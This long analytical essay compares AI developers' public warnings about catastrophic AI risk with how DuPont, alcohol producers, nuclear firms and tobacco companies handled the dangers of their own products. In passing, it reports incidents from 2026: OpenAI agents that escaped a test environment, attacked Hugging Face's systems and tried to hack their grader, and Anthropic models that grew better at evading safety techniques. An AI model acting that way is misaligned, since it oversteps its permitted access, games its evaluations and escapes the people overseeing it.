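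British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont's scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. DuPont had for years treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of a worldwide limit. Although it still saw no immediate hazard, it reasoned that limiting emissions would be prudent because science could not specify a safe rate of growth.

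Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC production. Three senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, but its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying that the company stood by its 1975 commitment (Greenpeace). Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere. Within days of the report, and three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

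DuPont said that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but the company had considered them two years earlier. CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to need expensive engineering that few rivals could match. Customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the protocol and the resulting shortages (The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*).

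The plan was still risky. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry" reported at the time that the main substitutes were at least five years away and might fail their safety tests, as another promising compound just had. Some electronics companies then switched to water-based cleaning and no longer needed DuPont's chemicals. Congress taxed the windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, over DuPont's objections.

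DuPont also kept resisting deadlines that it later met or accepted. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991 it brought its own deadline for CFCs forward to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the protocol has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont's support helped by showing governments that a phase-out was practical.

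### "Drink responsibly"

People have always known that drunkenness is dangerous, so alcohol producers never had to make a dramatic admission of it. The whisky maker Seagram published an advertisement urging moderation in 1934, a year after Prohibition ended. According to *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017), modern "responsible drinking" campaigns date from the early 1970s, and public health bodies ran most of the first ones. Producers later took up the message.

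By telling customers to "drink responsibly", alcohol producers admit only that some people drink badly. The slogan leaves out harm from the alcohol itself, including cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed alcoholic drinks as carcinogenic in 1988. It also lets producers appear concerned without naming an amount. In one British study, many young adults took the slogan to mean that they should drink, but within unspecified personal limits (*Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults*). The same study found that independent advertisements about the consequences of heavy drinking reduced viewers' urge to drink, as measured immediately after viewing.

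Some messages may even backfire. *Effect of Health Messages on Alcohol Attitudes and Intentions* (Moss, Evans and Albery, 2017) tested 94 British drinkers aged 16 and 17. Those who actively engaged with a responsible drinking message came to view drunkenness more favourably. The sample was small and the study measured attitudes straight after the session, so the result is weak evidence of how much teenagers go on to drink. A harmful effect also doesn't prove that a company acted in bad faith. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* (Kersbergen and Field, 2017) notes that public health campaigns can also increase drinking in the short term, perhaps because they show people alcohol.

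Producers benefit more clearly in regulation, where a weak warning can make a stronger compulsory one seem unnecessary. Britain left most alcohol marketing to industry self-regulation, and few independent warnings appeared there. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of research in several countries, found that industry-backed labels tended to be small, voluntary and hard to remember. In Australia, about a third of products carried one, usually on the back and covering less than 5 percent of the label.

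### Did the nuclear industry ever warn of catastrophe?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives have invented a new tactic by advertising the dangers of their products. He contrasts them with the nuclear energy industry, which he says "always minimized the risk" or the scale of an accident.

This is largely right about how companies sold nuclear power to the public, but "always" goes too far. In the 1950s American manufacturers told Congress that they could not build reactors without protection from the cost of a catastrophic accident. Westinghouse said it could not stake its financial stability on the business. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability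 for an accident at $560 million, about 8 percent of the estimated property damage.

Before they had a commercial industry to defend, the companies acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible, but they did so in hearings and stressed that such an accident was very unlikely. They wanted to shift most of the financial risk to the government and the public, not to persuade customers that reactors were powerful.

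Individual nuclear scientists were blunter. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped invent the most common type of reactor, wrote in 1972 that nuclear experts had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering abundant energy that would require society to guard the technology and its waste for a very long time. Weinberg thought the bargain worth making. He lost his post the following year after clashing with officials over reactor safety, so his candour was almost certainly not an industry strategy.

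### When a warning leads to change

DuPont changed the most, largely because it could afford to. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a ban would create demand for more profitable substitutes. Philip Morris International also had a replacement for cigarettes, but no law forced it to stop selling them, so it could sell both. Shell had nothing that would earn as much as oil and gas, and alcohol producers had no comparable substitute.

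A company's support for regulation is therefore a better sign of change if the rules would restrict what it sells now. By that measure, DuPont's position in 1986 was more convincing than its 1975 promise or Shell's film. Such support can still be useful when it is self-interested. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy", and recommend that regulators look for others like it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont later also backed a phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced many CFCs but contributed to global warming.

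### Later and smaller warnings

Most of these companies admitted the danger after outsiders had established it. Philip Morris waited 35 years after the Surgeon General's report and acted under pressure from lawsuits. DuPont announced a full phase-out 14 years after the first scientific warning. Shell admitted the danger sooner, but it too was repeating a conclusion that scientists had already published. The main exception was the reactor makers, who spoke early because they wanted a limit on their liability.

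The dangers were also smaller than the human extinction that some AI developers warn about. Cigarettes have killed many millions of people, but one smoker at a time, and Philip Morris never had to warn that they might kill everyone. DuPont's 1986 statement mentioned skin cancer and damage to crops and marine life. Shell foresaw famines and refugees across the world, but it did not tell schoolchildren that its product might cause human extinction.

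## Why AI companies warn about their own products, and where the comparison fails

Leaders of the largest AI developers have made the claim that Shell left out of its film. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did many academics. No cigarette maker said anything comparable about its own product, so the statement is hard to reconcile with a doubt campaign. Some critics reply that the warnings also protect the companies, but in a different way.

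### What the companies warned of and what they asked for

Two weeks before signing, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI was less welcoming to the rules Europe was writing. *Time* reported that it had told EU officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not be considered inherently high-risk. In the week before the statement, Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. That July, Amodei warned the Senate that AI might soon help far more people carry out biological attacks, and called for a testing and auditing regime. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

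OpenAI later turned against licensing. It opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, in 2024. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. The question was leading, but Altman had proposed something fairly similar two years earlier. Anthropic became more supportive of regulation. It gave SB 1047 qualified support only after winning amendments, then endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025.

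In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Yet he recommended starting with transparency laws (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which are a mild response to such a danger.

By September Amodei wanted to go further, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He committed Anthropic to giving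 outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree, with help from their governments, to limit the pace of development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for federal legislation, including compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that builds AI.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would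 check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. For each word in a sample (strictly, each fragment of a word), a tester records the probability the model gave to that word coming next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

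Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a second stage in which developers teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

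### Do they believe it?

If these executives believe their warnings, we would expect them to have given similar ones before they had AI to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, some five years before Anthropic existed. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

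One would also expect the companies' staff to be worried, and at least some are. The blogger Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Neither statement is a confidential memo, but someone who has just resigned has little reason to repeat the company's marketing. This differs considerably from tobacco, where British American Tobacco's researchers were more alarmed about smoking in private than the company was in public.

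People with no AI company to promote share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In a survey that year by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, 2,778 researchers responded, enough to show that the fear extends beyond a few executives.

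Government testers have confirmed that AI models have some of the abilities the companies warn about. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's newest models could take over a simulated company network without human help, although the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. This finding supports the warnings about cyberattacks much better than the ones about extinction.

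One objection is that someone who really feared extinction would not build the technology. Amodei replies that AI's risks depend on who builds it and how. He argues that other companies and authoritarian states will build it anyway, and that a careful company in the lead can influence the others to adopt safer practices. The argument is coherent, but an ambitious company would want to keep building AI in any case, so outsiders can't judge its sincerity from its decision to continue.

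Sacrifices are better evidence that a company means its warnings. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far the pause set the company back. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the company's perplexity figures would help competitors.

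Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Like DuPont's 1975 promise about CFCs, this leaves the company to decide what evidence would be enough.

### Danger as advertising

Trent thinks talk of "existential risk" works as marketing for Anthropic. A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. If the warnings are mainly advertising, we would expect them to focus on what the models can do and to appear around launches and share sales.

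Some of these warnings fit a commercial motive. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. The decision brought enormous publicity to a model that turned out to be fairly harmless. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz read the January essay partly as "a positioning statement".

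The advertising explanation best fits an open letter from August 2026. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others warned that hospitals, technology firms and other businesses could soon face AI-enabled attacks and had only a short time to prepare (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Several signatories sell AI that finds and fixes security flaws, so although the warning may well have been right, it also gave businesses a reason to buy their products.

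Amodei's September essay is a much worse advertisement. He described agents that attacked strangers' computers and tried to cheat their graders, and added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. A company trying to sell agents would describe them as powerful and obedient. His account would worry a bank deciding whether to let such agents handle its accounts. Publicity about danger can also lead to government intervention. Two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw a related model. Advertising may explain the timing and tone of some warnings, but it doesn't explain why they include the details most likely to put customers off.

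### Diversion from present harms

In an April 2026 article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives talk about future harm. In spring 2023, European legislators negotiating the AI Act were worried about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made.

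Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in what officials said. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message worked.

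Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act "a few months" after the speech, but the Commission did not propose its delay until November 2025, more than two years later. In between, legislators finished the Act, including its rules on hiring and credit decisions, and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models because of the "systemic" risks they might pose. In Europe, fear of catastrophe seems to have increased AI developers' obligations.

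He also cites the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most advanced models, a pause that none of the executives who signed it observed. That charge is fair against Elon Musk, who signed and set up xAI the same month, but it does not apply to Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who never signed. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

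Companies do not bring up extinction in court when accused of a present harm, though they presumably would if the purpose of their warnings were diversion. Where such a harm could cost them money, they have used the tobacco industry's older arguments. OpenAI answered the Raine family by citing Adam's earlier illness and his alleged misuse of ChatGPT, and Kayser-Bril himself notes that experts for Meta and YouTube called the evidence of addiction too weak.

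Not everyone in the industry has found talk of existential risk useful. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running the AI developer Inflection, called it "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy, bias and facial recognition (Fortune, 2023).

Whatever the companies intended, warnings of catastrophe could crowd out other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect on concern about present harms in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic danger from AI, harm it already does, or its benefits, then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried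 about present harms. Even after the most dramatic warnings, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities.

This is good evidence that people can worry about one danger without worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or about journalists and foundations, who have limited space and money. A few headlines in an experiment also influence people much less than years of speeches by famous executives. Hoes was suitably careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

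The limited legislative record is consistent with this. Within about two weeks in autumn 2025, California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and its law on companion chatbots. Colorado passed its law on discrimination by AI a year after the extinction statement, and the later dispute over it was mainly about cost. Even so, legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

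In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously and object to extreme positions on either side.

### A bid to write the rules

Warnings can also shape the law without distracting anyone. A company that persuades legislators of a danger may then offer itself as the expert on how to measure and control it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a cruder version of this point in 2025, when he accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this.

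Yew and Judge (2025) develop a more careful version in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can avoid the law, for example by designing a product that falls outside the law's definitions, or it can change the law, which Wu thought companies did mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can serve both purposes. Google, for instance, told the EU that prioritizing privacy technology, which protects users, would make it difficult to prove compliance with dataset rules or to give officials direct access to the data.

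Yew and Judge argue that tests of dangerous abilities can help to change the law. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that such tests were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. During the SB 1047 debate, Amodei wrote that the science was young and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think this encourages voluntary promises and makes companies the technical authority on their own products. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying about what the tests are for.

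They identify the closest thing to "more research is needed" in the companies' safety talk. A developer can say that AI may be catastrophic and also that nobody knows enough to regulate it, while controlling much of the research that would settle the matter. But in 2023 it was largely true that nobody knew enough, and a company that said so sincerely should accept firmer rules as the tests improve. Anthropic has done this, at least on paper, by moving from support for transparency laws in January 2026 to support for compulsory audits and speed limits in November.

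A company aiming at regulatory capture would also favour rules that it can meet and its rivals cannot. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have had that effect. But OpenAI dropped the idea as it grew and had more of a lead to protect, which is the opposite of what one would expect from such a company. Its position seems to have followed the political mood in Washington more closely than any plan to keep out competitors.

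OpenAI's latest proposal gives developers a lot of control, because they would agree on the limits and no outside body has a role in enforcing them yet. It slightly resembles Operation Berkshire, but the cigarette makers secretly limited what they would concede to governments, whereas OpenAI has publicly proposed to limit the product. Agreements between competitors can also break competition law, even when meant to make a product safer, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

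Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks why the industry should then be allowed to regulate itself. Early experience with outside evaluators gives some reason to ask. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable fear for a company trying to slow the race, but a company trying to win could give the same reason for withholding evidence. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and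 to say whether its findings depended on it.

Altman and Amodei were worried about AI before they had companies to defend, so the simplest explanation for the warnings is that they believe them. Self-interest is more useful for understanding the remedies, which have often been voluntary, distant or under the companies' own control.

### No settled science to deny

By the time of the Plaza Hotel meeting, people were already dying of lung cancer, and researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers. Many of the harms people fear most from AI have not happened. No AI developer can hide evidence about extinction comparable to the evidence on smoking, because nobody has such evidence.

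Scientists also still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, whereas by the mid-1960s they agreed that smoking was harmful. Hinton thinks the danger is serious, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with him and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world. A company that sides with LeCun is therefore not denying an established finding, and one that sides with Hinton could even be accused of making an uncertain danger look settled, the reverse of a doubt campaign. The difference from smoking is smaller for cyberattacks, since real incidents occurred in 2026, and it disappears for harms such as scams and biased decisions, for which evidence already exists.

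AI developers also publish evidence against themselves. They report failures in system cards, and Anthropic has begun releasing figures on its own operations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is now done by AI, how well staff can oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic chose the measures itself, but they give the public a way to notice if oversight is falling behind. The cigarette makers kept comparable knowledge of their product confidential until courts forced them to release it.

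Finally, the AI companies argue with one another in public, and some of them and their executives fund rival super PACs. A doubt campaign needs a common message. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee would have been little use if Philip Morris had been telling newspapers that cigarettes were deadly. But the disagreement among AI companies has narrowed recently. Trent reports that within hours of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed it. Such agreement would be worrying if the companies used it to resist an outside regulator, but so far they have agreed mostly that they should slow down.

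### One company, three positions

Within two and a half years, OpenAI warned of future catastrophe, opposed a safety bill and played down a present harm. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. In October 2025 it emphasized that conversations about mental health emergencies were rare rather than how many people were having them.

These positions are compatible because they concern different harms, and different people in a large company usually handle them. Safety researchers study future models, lawyers defend the company against bereaved families, and lobbyists deal with legislatures. OpenAI's openness about extinction is therefore no evidence that it has been open about risks to teenagers. Nor will Altman's fear of extinction be shown to be false if the states suing OpenAI prove that executives suppressed warnings about ChatGPT.

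A company's warnings are hardest to reconcile with its lobbying when both concern the same harm. After the August 2026 letter on cyberattacks, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards while warning of the danger. The consumer group's charge is too broad, because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and was paying for a campaign for stricter rules. It fits OpenAI better. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which dealt with the sort of catastrophe Altman had warned about, arguing that such rules should be federal. Seven months later, with no federal rules in place, the company asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That arrangement would have left the public to rely on the company's own promises, though asking for it did not contradict anything OpenAI had said about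 the danger.

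## Detecting a doubt campaign before internal documents surface

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's public warnings with its public lobbying, but they can't see what its executives told one another, which is the kind of evidence that eventually proved the case against the cigarette makers. Those companies met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953, but most of their files became public only after a legal settlement in 1998. Historians published their account of Operation Berkshire 23 years after tobacco executives met near Bath. Congress may vote on a federal AI law in 2027, probably without most of the AI companies' internal files.

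Parts of the tobacco campaign were visible at the time. In January 1954 the tobacco companies jointly published the Frank Statement in newspapers, so anyone could see that they were acting together. From 1964 anyone could also compare their claims with the Surgeon General's report. But outsiders did not know whether the executives believed what they were saying. AI developers publish much more about what they know, and no joint denial like the Frank Statement has appeared.

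### What is already public

The table shows how far each kind of public record can help with the three tests for a doubt campaign.

| Public record | Did the company know of the harm? | Did it say otherwise in public? | Did companies coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and incident reports | Yes, for harms it tested or noticed | Only in comparison with its other statements | No |
| Share prospectuses | Partly, since lawyers also list remote risks | Only in comparison with its other statements | No |
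| Speeches, advertisements and evidence to legislators | Rarely | Yes, if the company already knew better | Weakly, through matching wording |
| Complaints in lawsuits | Allegation only | Allegation only | Allegation only |
| Internal messages in court files | Yes | Yes, if the dates fit | Sometimes |
| Staff testimony | Yes, for what the witness saw | Yes, for what the witness saw | Sometimes |
| Lobbying and campaign finance reports | No | No | They can show joint spending, but not a joint message |

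System cards are good evidence of what a company knew and when, because the company writes and dates them, but they leave out whatever it chose not to test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies have no general duty to share their internal research, although California's SB 53 now requires some reporting on catastrophic risks.

Share prospectuses are a newer source. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern threats to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's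 filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of candour, because companies write it partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. A clearer sign that a company is not being candid is that it describes something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as hypothetical when Cambridge Analytica had already obtained some. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors but has little on risks to everyone else. That is a fair reason to want a similar document for the public, but weak evidence that Anthropic is hiding something, since the law requires a prospectus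 to inform investors.

Some internal messages have already come out in court. In a memorandum that became public in September 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft quoted Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). In February 2024 OpenAI had told the court that ChatGPT was in no way a substitute for a subscription to *The New York Times*. The two statements appear to conflict, but the filing would count as deception only if Turley wrote his message first and the people who approved the filing knew of it or shared Turley's view. The harm is also to publishers' income, not users' safety.

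The same memorandum shows how easily readers can make too much of an internal message. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote of perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor in Human History"* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this as a confession. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in human history"*, Hecht was predicting how people around the world would see language models. A scientist who warns colleagues of public anger has not necessarily admitted to theft. Microsoft's own measurements are harder to explain away, because they show that clicks through to news sites fell by up to 94 percent when people used its Copilot assistant (Constantin, 2026, *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*).

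Employees can reveal what a company knows years before a court releases its internal documents. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Less than two years later Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, contradicted his former chief executive on television, and the company sued him. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, so the silence of former staff before then is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

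The states' lawsuits bear most directly on whether a company said one thing and knew another. California's suit concerns the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If OpenAI missed the signs, it was careless, but if it saw them and went on promising constant oversight, it was deceiving people. California makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it thinks them true but has yet to prove them. Texas has also sued OpenAI, over ChatGPT's safety for children among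 other things (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. This combination is useful because investigators can compare what a company advertised with what it had recorded at the time. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the agency normally keeps such files confidential unless it goes to court, so legislators may not see them soon.

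Outsiders can also test the products without access to internal documents. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. A chatbot that does this gives users a more favorable picture of its maker, but the maker may not have intended it, because the model could have learned the pattern from its training data.

Lobbying records are the most plentiful source and probably the least useful. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology company. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. American companies must report which bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed them, and Project On Government Oversight notes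 that some companies want more oversight. Campaign money is similarly hard to interpret. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, but that total combines money from supporters and opponents of stricter rules.

### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the industry's influence entirely from public sources. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" through which companies can bend regulation, using earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies and ten months of weekly meetings at which seven experts discussed news reports. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

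- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who take jobs with companies they used to regulate
- influence over other businesses, for instance by setting technical standards
- evasion of existing law
- influence over research and public debate, which includes playing down harm

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

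The team found 249 instances, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters sample. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Breaches of existing laws and strained readings of them were among the most common. The team also found arguments that it considered justifications for capture in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

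The counting involved a lot of judgement. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles, had at least one in common on another 44, and had none in common on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one annotator had classed a partnership between the AI developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, but the team decided that this label should cover only explicit threats. Some disagreement is natural with 27 labels, and the discussion caught simple oversights, but a different team could have arrived at a very different total.

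The choice of articles mattered just as much. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 hand-collected articles (40 percent) but only 2 of the 75 in the Reuters sample (3 percent). Neither figure measures how much AI companies lobby. The first is high because the researchers deliberately filled that collection with stories about capture, and the second is low because news agencies seldom report lobbying, even though it goes on constantly.

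Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be right, but their count can't establish it. They write that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in work that Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture either.

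Publicity about the study went further than the study did. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* begins by saying that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This is true, but the researchers built their list of techniques partly from studies of those industries, so they were bound to find some resemblance. They also had no comparison group, and the same exercise on news about airlines or farming might produce a similar number. In their own summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, but they applied that search only to the 75 from Reuters.

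An industry can use many of the 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and breaking the law, without casting doubt on anything. The list is still a good guide to where an investigator might look, but it does not help in deciding how much any one discovery should count.

### How far should one piece of evidence move a verdict?

Bayes' rule, which the simulated policymakers followed in Weatherall and colleagues' model, can also help detect a doubt campaign. To update the odds that a company belongs to one, one multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a campaign divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. The percentages below are invented to show how the method works.

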